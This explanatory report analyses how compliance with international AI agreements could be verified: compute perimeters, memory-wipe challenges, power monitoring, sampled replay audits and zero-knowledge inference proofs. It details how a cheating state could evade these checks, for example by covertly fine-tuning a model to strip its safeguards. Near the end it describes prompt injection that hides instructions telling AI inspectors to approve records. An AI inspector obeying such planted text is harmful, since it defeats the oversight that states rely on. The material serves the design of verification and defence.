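Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI needed about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The example below shows how long the same number of operations would take in perimeters of different sizes. It is arithmetic, not a measurement. It assumes that each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers), that training achieves 40 per cent of this speed, and that the accelerators do nothing else. A unit of 256 would need

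2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (256 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 195 million seconds ≈ 6.2 years.

| Accelerators | Example | Time at 10¹⁵ operations per second each | Time if each is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Nvidia's NVL72 rack | 22 years | 4.4 years |
| 256 | The unit in Cankaya's estimates | 6.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 576 | Nvidia's planned NVL576 | 2.8 years | 6.6 months |
| 9,000 | One of Google's largest pods | 64 days | 13 days |
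| 200,000 | A site the size of Colossus 1 | 2.9 days | 14 hours |

The examples only illustrate the number of accelerators, because real accelerators differ in speed. The last column is realistic for recent accelerators using 8-bit arithmetic.

A six-year training run would be of little use to a cheater because the model would be obsolete long before the run finished. But GPT-4 is a rough point of comparison, because newer frontier models take more operations to train, while better methods let developers reach GPT-4's level with fewer.

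Smaller jobs fit easily. In 35 days, the 256 accelerators could perform the 3.1 × 10²³ operations that OpenAI reported for GPT-3, its large model of 2020. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a comparatively small amount of new data, takes far less. By a common rule of thumb, training needs six operations per parameter and token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and the prover fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, the unit needs

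6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ ÷ (256 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5,900 seconds ≈ 1.6 hours.

The hardware also has enough memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up 8 terabytes at the 8 bytes per parameter that Lucid Computing assumes for training, and 256 H100s have about 20 terabytes of fast memory. A prover could therefore remove an approved model's safeguards or train it for a forbidden task within an afternoon.

The result can also be small. If the prover trained only a 100-megabyte addition to a model, sending it out would take three months at Cankaya's hoped-for 100 bits per second, but less than two days at 5 kilobits per second. The prover could also leave the altered model in the pod and use it there.

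### Why a count of chips goes out of date

Cankaya describes copper-linked systems growing from 72 to 576 GPUs. An operator can't easily split one of these systems between two perimeters, so the smallest practical perimeter grows too.

Each accelerator is also getting faster. In the table, a rack of 72 fast accelerators finishes sooner than 256 of the slower ones. A system with 576 fast accelerators has about 11 times the computing power of the 256 slower ones, although both count as "a few hundred accelerators". An agreement that fixed only the number of chips per perimeter would permit more secret work with every new generation. To avoid this, the parties could limit the operations per second and the memory inside each perimeter, and review the limits when new hardware arrives.

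Larger racks can also help the verifier. If one rack can serve a model that used to need 32 servers, each rack can have its own perimeter, and less traffic has to pass between racks. But copper makes the inside of the rack harder to tap, so the verifier would have even less evidence of what the rack was doing.

### Whether memory contents matter

Researchers disagree about whether the verifier needs to know what a rack holds in memory. Some think the contents don't matter as long as the verifier checks every bit the rack sends out, so money for memory checks would be better spent on replay and on closing other routes out of the building.

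The opposing view is that the verifier will never check every bit, because replay leaves some data unexplained and shielding lets some signals through. If the rack also has spare computing power, the prover can produce something valuable and leak it slowly. Periodic memory checks would add a second defence by destroying any secret work that had accumulated.

Memory wipes would be most useful against a large training run spread over many pods that rarely communicate, because each pod must keep the model's changing weights and other training data for weeks. If the verifier had each pod's memory erased every day, the prover would have to bring this data back in. A traffic cap of 1 megabyte per second would let in only 86 gigabytes a day, about 1 per cent of the 8 terabytes in the example above.

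Erasing memory does less against small jobs. A fine-tuning run of 1.6 hours could finish between two daily wipes. A search for the best of many designs needs to store only the best one so far, which might take a few bytes. Against these jobs, the verifier needs to limit the spare computing power.

The main proposals differ in how much weight they give memory checks. Cankaya makes network taps the default and memory checks optional, mainly because the measuring device has to be much closer to the memory than a tap does, which makes it more complicated and expensive to install. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of Amodo's tests, presents wipes, combined with taps, recomputation and protection against side channels, as a way to check that the prover has declared all its work.

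The better replay works, the weaker the case for checking memory. If the unexplained traffic really were only 100 bits per second, memory checks would add little protection against the export of whole models, but they would matter much more at a megabit per second.

### How a memory wipe works

Cankaya defines a memory challenge as a timed question that a machine has to answer about its own contents. The verifier can use it to confirm that certain data, such as an approved model, is present. It can also use it to confirm that there is no free space left, which proves that the machine has overwritten everything else:

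1. Fill. The machine writes random numbers to all its memory. The verifier either sends these numbers or supplies a short starting value from which the machine calculates them. Random numbers can't be compressed, so they leave no room for other data.
2. Ask. The verifier requests the contents of a position that the prover could not have predicted.
3. Time. The machine reads the number at that position and returns it, while a device under the verifier's control measures the delay.
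4. Compare. The verifier checks the number against the one it expects. It treats a wrong or late answer as a failure.
5. Reload. After many such questions, the operator loads an approved model and resumes work.

The time limit is there because a cheater could delete some of the random numbers and get them back when asked. It might fetch them from another machine or calculate them again. Cankaya gives typical delays for the places where the data could be:

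| Where the machine gets the number | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Its own working memory | 70 to 200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's working memory | 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3,000 to 6,000 nanoseconds |

The network card makes the measured times vary by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. Cankaya calculates that the extra delay of a remote answer would be about ten times this variation. But the measuring device would have to be at the server's network port, and the server would need software that bypasses the operating system's handling of network traffic.

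These figures come from product data and tests of separate components. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device anywhere on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Older methods mostly avoid the problem by placing the timer next to the memory. In one system for mobile phones, the preferred timer was the phone's own SIM card, because network delays varied too much.

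If the verifier can't distinguish two machines by timing, it has to disconnect them or fill both at the same moment. Otherwise the prover could move its secret data to one while wiping the other. In a pod, this means stopping all the servers together. Cankaya expects the wipe to take tens of minutes, or hours if it includes the drives, and the pod can't serve customer requests during that time.

Other researchers are looking for tests whose results are hard to falsify on the GPU itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers the case where the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor its host computer. It explores four kinds of measurement that use calculations with a known minimum number of consecutive steps and calculations that need a lot of memory.

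*notes on software based compute usage verification* tries to define a perfect test of this kind as one where, if the prover computes anything other than its assigned task during the test, the verifier reports it with at least a set probability. The definition leaves out communication between GPUs, which is the main difficulty in a real pod.

### Amodo's first test

Amodo first tested the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The program overwrote more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached drive. Amodo then measured the method on a server with H200 GPUs.

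The machines calculated the random numbers themselves. Sending them over a network would have been simpler, but samdorey estimates that the 500 terabytes needed for a large rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. However, a cheater whose machines can calculate the numbers could delete them and calculate them again when asked.

Amodo's program therefore derives each number from earlier ones with a hash function and stores only numbers that take many steps to recreate. It discards the rest, which makes the calculation very wasteful. Filling 130 gibibytes requires 4.4 billion stored numbers but 9.1 trillion hashes. One processor computed about 40.9 million hashes per second:

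9.1 × 10¹² ÷ (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds ≈ 62 hours.

To save time, Amodo divided the memory into pieces, each with a shorter chain of calculations, and filled them in parallel. Each chain must still be long enough that a cheater can't recreate it within the time limit for answers. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the processor could compute 40,900 hashes, and chose a chain that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recreate.

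With this change, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a tray in Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. samdorey scaled this figure up from measurements on Amodo's hardware, and nobody has run the complete wipe on a GB200. One wipe a day would take up 3 per cent of the tray's working time. Wiping every few minutes, as Clymer suggested, is impossible at this speed.

The drives take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte drive was advertised to write at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes per second after about 12 gibibytes and took about 95 minutes to fill. From this, samdorey estimates that filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once or using newer drives could shorten this. Operators could also keep the drives outside the perimeter, but every transfer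 between them and the accelerators would then have to cross it.

The time limit is the weakest part of the test as a defence against a state. One millisecond is 500 to 1,000 times as long as a server needs to fetch data from a neighbour, so meeting the limit does not show that the data was local. The margin against recalculation is also narrow, because a processor that hashes twice as fast could compute 81,800 hashes in the same time. The verifier would have to know the real speed of the prover's machines or choose longer chains, which would slow the wipe.

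The wipe also misses some memory, because the program and the hardware drivers have to stay in memory. Samdorey thinks a minimal operating system could reduce this to less than one gibibyte. That is too little for the state of a large training run but enough for the 100-megabyte addition in the earlier example. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches, or how long the questions and answers would take.

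### Comparing declared work with capacity

In resource accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the prover uses whichever methods suit each job to show that a large share of the chips' time went to permitted work. It then argues that the remaining operations are too few to break the agreement.

Cankaya proposes that the verifier simulate the prover's hardware. The simulation calculates how much memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work should use, and the verifier compares this with the tokens or gradients the machines produced. Suppose a unit of 256 GPUs should produce 400,000 tokens per second under its declared settings, but the taps record only 385,000. The missing 3.75 per cent corresponds to the output of about ten GPUs. Those GPUs would need more than 160 years to perform the operations used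 to train GPT-4, but less than two days for the fine-tuning example.

A similar gap is far more serious when a single perimeter surrounds the whole building, because 5 per cent of 200,000 accelerators could match GPT-4's training compute in 58 days.

A full load of customer requests does not mean that the chips have no capacity left. When a model generates text, the accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. DeepSeek's servers produced about 14,800 tokens per second with eight GPUs, and its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At roughly two operations per parameter,

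14,800 × 2 × 37 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Eight GPUs that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would use only about 14 per cent of their arithmetic capacity. This rough calculation omits some of the model's work, and a second job would compete for memory, but it shows why Cankaya wants to account for memory and bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

Honest operators also waste capacity. Demand falls at night, and chips wait for one another. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the job strictly requires. A prover could exaggerate this overhead, or claim to use slow software while running a faster version, and use the difference for secret work. Replay can help detect the faster software, because small rounding differences show which routines and batch sizes the prover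 used, but it can't show what a supposedly idle chip was doing.

Cankaya refers only to unpublished work on comparing simulated capacity with actual output. He describes no trial on a working pod, so it's unclear how small the unexplained share could become in practice.

### What electricity can add

A power meter outside the servers could show whether supposedly idle machines are really idle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a meter could miss. The meter can miss work because the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. An operator can run its declared work with little energy, let the verifier believe it used more, and use the difference to run a secret job.

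Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran only declared work at full speed. They cap it in two ways. The energy must be available, and the secret job must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42 per cent of the machine's capacity and the secret job uses 8-bit numbers, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation and run twice as fast:

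energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16.

The 0.26 accounts for uncertainty about the power that the machine uses without computing. The result exceeds 1 because each of the faster 8-bit operations counts as one operation. This upper limit combines every assumption that favours the cheater, and the secret operations that used the least energy in the experiment only multiplied zeros. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that would hide at least 0.41, so a power meter alone is weak evidence.

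The limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can, among other things, rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions. That would leave room for undeclared work equivalent to about 15 accelerators in a unit of 256, but 11,800 on a site with 200,000. Kimpson and colleagues took their measurements from the GPU's own energy counter, which they relied on as a laboratory instrument. They have not yet repeated the measurements with external meters and groups of GPUs.

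The pattern of a GPU's supply current contains more information than its total energy use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one H200 and recorded more than 23 hours of activity. A detection program given only examples of declared inference and idling detected all 188 periods of training hidden between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. In separate recordings, it also detected training that ran alongside inference on spare capacity.

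The test used a small model with 168 million parameters, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector. The detector also depends on an honest initial recording of the prover's machines. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one type of hidden training, and it raised no more alarms on declared work than before. Running known training as a test did not reveal the problem, because the detector still recognised training that ran alone on the GPU.

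## What sampled checks prove and how disputes would be settled

Auditors can't replay everything a large site does. In an example from Cankaya's system overview, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, and auditors check about 11,000 of them, or one in 1.6 million. Even such a small sample can limit how many records are false. Whether it deters a state also depends on what happens after a check fails.

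### The chance of catching a false record

Let *p* be the share of false records, for example answers from a forbidden model that the prover attributed to an approved one. A record picked at random is honest with a probability of 1 − *p*. If the verifier picks *n* records independently, the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore

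1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 1,000 checks have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, and 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula. Each pick has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a false record whether the prover has a million records or 17 billion, so more records don't require a larger sample, just as a pollster needs no larger sample for a larger country.

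The same formula shows how much cheating a clean audit rules out:

| Checks without a failure | Share of false records ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 99.995% |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the share of false records had been higher than the stated limit, at least 95 out of 100 such audits would have found one. It does not mean that the prover is 95 per cent likely to be honest.

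Deterring cheating can take fewer checks than detecting it with high confidence. If exposure would harm a state twenty times as much as cheating could benefit it, a detection probability just above 5 per cent is enough, and 52 checks achieve that when the cheating share is 0.1 per cent. A state that cheats every day also faces a new sample every day, so its risk accumulates. At 100 checks a day, the cumulative risk of detection grows from 9.5 per cent on the first day to 95 per cent after a month.

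### Limits of the formula

The formula assumes that the prover cannot predict which records will be sampled or change a record after learning the sample. The verifier therefore picks records only after receiving their hashes, which commit the prover to the records' contents.

It also assumes that auditors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only a share *d* of them, the chance of detection falls to

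1 − (1 − *p* × *d*)ⁿ.

With *d* at 10 per cent, 3,000 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of catching a false share of 0.1 per cent. If a violation looks exactly like permitted work, *d* is zero and no number of checks will find it.

Even a small share of false answers can be a large number. If 11,000 checks find none, the verifier can rule out a share above about 0.028 per cent, but at 17 billion requests a day there could still be about 4.8 million false answers daily. At 600 tokens each, those answers would contain almost 3 billion tokens.

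The size of the fleet does matter if the prover needs only a fixed number of forbidden answers. A million a day would be 0.006 per cent of 17 billion, and 11,000 checks would find at least one on slightly less than half of days. In a fleet a tenth as large, the same million would be ten times the share, and the checks would almost certainly find one on the first day. An agreement that fixed the number of checks per site would therefore let the largest sites hide the most forbidden answers.

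Finally, auditors can only sample what the taps recorded, so no sample can reveal a secret job that never sends anything past a tap.

Checking smaller units takes less compute per check. Cankaya suggests replaying single forward passes instead of whole answers, since one pass is often enough to identify the model. However, one pass rarely shows what somebody used the model for.

### Proofs instead of replay

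Replay requires auditors' computers to open the prover's records, which zero-knowledge proofs would avoid. With such a proof, the prover convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. The statement has the form

"I know secret data *w* such that *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*."

*C* is a public computation, here the model's forward pass, with public input *x* and public output *y*. The secret data *w* includes the weights and all intermediate results. Under a treaty, the prompts and answers are secret too, so they would belong to *w*. The public values would then be the tap's hashes and a commitment to the approved model, and the proof would have to show that the secret text produces the recorded hash.

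A verifier can check a long computation quickly by using random tests. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that *A* × *B* = *D*, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *D* × *r*.

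This takes only three million multiplications. If *D* is wrong anywhere, the two sides almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems use related tests for every step of a computation. The prover commits to its intermediate results before it learns the random numbers, so it can't adjust the results to pass. Other random values hide the secret data.

Xia and colleagues note that making a proof takes much more compute than checking one. Sampling keeps the total compute manageable. Cankaya's example uses zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. One GPU can make about 108 such proofs a day, so about 100 GPUs, or 0.05 per cent of the fleet, can make the 11,000 needed for the audit described above.

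Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times as large, because the computation zkLLM needed grew only with the square root of model size in its developers' tests. But those tests only covered models of up to 13 billion parameters. If the computation grew in proportion to model size, the same audit would take 10,000 GPUs, or 5 per cent of the fleet.

Newer systems are much faster. On 2 November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it tested on a 400-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 4 that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), from the same month, describes a system that proved 4,096 tokens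 from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds.

| System | Active parameters per token | GPU | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | A100 | About 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | About 44 | No |
| FlashProve | About 17 billion | H100 | About 110 | Yes |

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could make about 9,300 proofs a day, each covering 1,024 tokens. Cankaya's example needs 100 GPUs to make a similar number, although each of those proofs covers twice as much text. FlashProve's speed depends on making proofs in batches, but audits can wait for a batch to fill. A single proof takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method.

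Proving every request would still be far too expensive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU cost of running the model. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. The developer also has to spend 39 minutes committing to the weights, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests, enough for four years of audits at 11,000 requests a day.

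FlashProve's proofs cover less than a treaty would need. Solberg writes that, by default, each proof checks only the next token after a stretch of text. Another setting checks every token of an answer, but to a looser standard. FlashProve also can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time. Infobae reports that it reveals the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time needed to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

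Solberg's system checks whole answers, including the random choices between tokens, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Cankaya's example audit would reach that number in less than two days. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

### Rounding errors inside a proof

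For sampled audits, arithmetic is now a bigger obstacle than speed. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while AI accelerators use floating-point numbers and round after each step. The usual solution is to build a whole-number version of the model and prove what that version does.

FlashProve's whole-number version is a different model from the ordinary floating-point one and can give different answers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary floating-point answers with the whole-number version's most likely tokens. None matched from start to finish, so an exact check would have rejected all 192 honest answers.

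To pass the audit, an operator would have to serve the whole-number version to all its customers, even though auditors check only one request in 1.6 million. In Solberg's tests, a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. It scored 81.8 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 83.2 for the original, and 88.0 per cent on school mathematics problems, against 88.6. When handling 32 requests at a time, it generated text at 79 per cent of the speed of a common 8-bit version and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. A slowdown of that size across a whole site would cost far more than the 100 GPUs that make the proofs.

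Cankaya's program for imitating GPU rounding could in principle run inside a proof, which would let operators keep their usual models. He calls this an open problem and doesn't know how much overhead it would add. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove answers from ordinary floating-point services without changing those services. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. Part of the argument that this version preserves secrecy is also unfinished.

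Another approach samples within each computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the intermediate results and then opens a few of them along random paths through the model. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds for models with up to 7 billion parameters. But the check can miss an error outside the opened paths, which lowers *d* in the formula above. Each opened value also reveals something about the computation.

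For now, replay is more practical than proof for models in commercial use because it works with floating-point arithmetic and takes far less computing. But it requires a guarded auditing environment at every site, which the parties could close if proof methods were able to handle rounding.

### When an honest check fails

The sampling formula treats a single failure as proof of cheating, but a bit flip or a fault in the auditing software can make an honest record fail. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 checks. With 11,000 checks a day, the verifier would see about one failure a day from an honest prover and about four from a prover with 0.028 per cent false records.

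If the verifier raised the alarm only after five failures in one day, an honest prover would trigger it about twice a year. The chance of catching the cheater on a given day would fall from 95 to about 41 per cent. If the cheating continued at the same rate for a week, the chance of catching it during that week would be 97 per cent. Tolerating faults therefore delays the detection of steady cheating and can let a short burst go undetected.

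Faults also give a cheater an excuse. If other states would accept the excuse nine times out of ten, the expected penalty for getting caught would fall to a tenth. In the earlier example, the detection probability needed for deterrence would rise from 5 to 50 per cent.

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it, so that they know which false alarms are typical and what causes them. He also calls for an agreed escalation procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute the failure to either a technical error or malice. He does not specify the stages, and he regards the form of an investigation as partly a political question. The parts of his design would allow a sequence like this:

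1. Repeat the replay on all the clusters in the auditing environment. If the mismatch disappears, the auditing equipment probably caused it.
2. Challenge more records from the same server and the same period. A random bit flip should affect a single answer, a defective chip many answers from one server, and a software error every server with the same version.
3. Ask the prover for further evidence, such as activations it saved during the original computation, to find the step at which the results diverge.
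4. Inspect the server and test its components in a laboratory.
5. Refer the case to the two governments, together with a list of the explanations that the earlier stages have ruled out.

A careful cheater could imitate a real fault, for instance by producing all its false records on one server and then reporting that server as defective. But this would limit the cheating to what one server can do, and repeated failures of this kind would stand out.

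Each stage also exposes more of the prover's secrets, so a verifier might provoke disputes to learn them. This is another reason to limit faults in the auditing environment, as Cankaya proposes, because each fault can leak one bit to the verifier.

Each fault may leak more than one bit. If one fault were allowed in every 10,000 audits, a dishonest cluster that remembered earlier records could choose which audit to spoil, and that choice could convey about 13 bits. At 11,000 audits a day, a 256-bit encryption key would then leak in less than three weeks, instead of about eight months at one bit per fault. Erasing the cluster's memory after each audit would prevent it from leaking data from earlier records this way.

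Zero-knowledge proofs would remove this leak, because the verifier's devices would never handle the secret data. But they would make some honest faults harder to excuse. If a bit flip changes an answer while the server is generating it, the declared computation doesn't produce the recorded answer, so the prover can't make a valid proof. The parties would still need a procedure for such cases.

Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, in which governments acted on ambiguous technical evidence, as a warning about escalation. Nuclear information barriers have the opposite problem, because a bare "fail" leaves inspectors little to investigate. AI auditors have an advantage here because they can repeat a recorded computation as often as they like while the prover keeps the data. Cankaya asks which lessons from verifying limits on nuclear, chemical and biological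 weapons would carry over to AI, and leaves the question open.

### Judging what a model was used for

Replay can settle whether an approved model produced an answer, but deciding whether the answer was part of a fraud or an influence campaign takes judgement. People can't read thousands of confidential conversations a day at every site, and Cankaya wants to avoid manual inspection anyway. He proposes software inspectors, which are AI systems that examine the replayed records inside the auditing environment.

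He cites three forerunners, none of which tests this task under treaty conditions:

- Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's model Claude measurements such as a machine's power use, memory use and temperature. It judged whether the machine was training or running a model and how large the model was. It did not judge the content of any answers.
- Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing how customers use Claude, has caught coordinated misuse. Anthropic deliberately does not let its results trigger automatic penalties.
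- In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, a language model reads private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits each reply to two bits, but the protocol relies on trusted execution environments, which rival states would probably reject.

Cankaya gives no error rates for any of them, although an audit's value depends heavily on these rates. Suppose an inspector recognises half of all forbidden answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones. If 11 of 11,000 sampled answers (0.1 per cent) are forbidden, it will flag about 5 or 6 of those and about 110 permitted answers. Fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct, so the parties would need a second, more accurate check before accusing anyone.

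The prover can also influence the text the inspector reads, for example by hiding instructions in a prompt that tell the inspector to approve the record (prompt injection). Cankaya thinks inspectors don't have to be perfect as long as they catch enough violations and raise few false alarms. He lists their resistance to such attacks as an open problem, and asks whether inspectors will improve as fast as the systems they inspect.

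Because all clusters must agree, there is no verdict when different inspectors reach different results, as they reasonably may on an ambiguous answer. If every cluster ran the same inspector with exact replay, the results would match, but one successful prompt injection would then produce the same wrong result on all of them.

Some forbidden uses are also visible only across many answers. A single message from an influence campaign may look like an ordinary opinion. If a campaign accounted for a million of the 17 billion requests made each day, 11,000 random checks a day would pick two or more of its messages on only about 14 per cent of days. The chance would improve if the verifier could follow up a suspicious answer by challenging other records from the same customer, but the prover's manifest would have to link those records.
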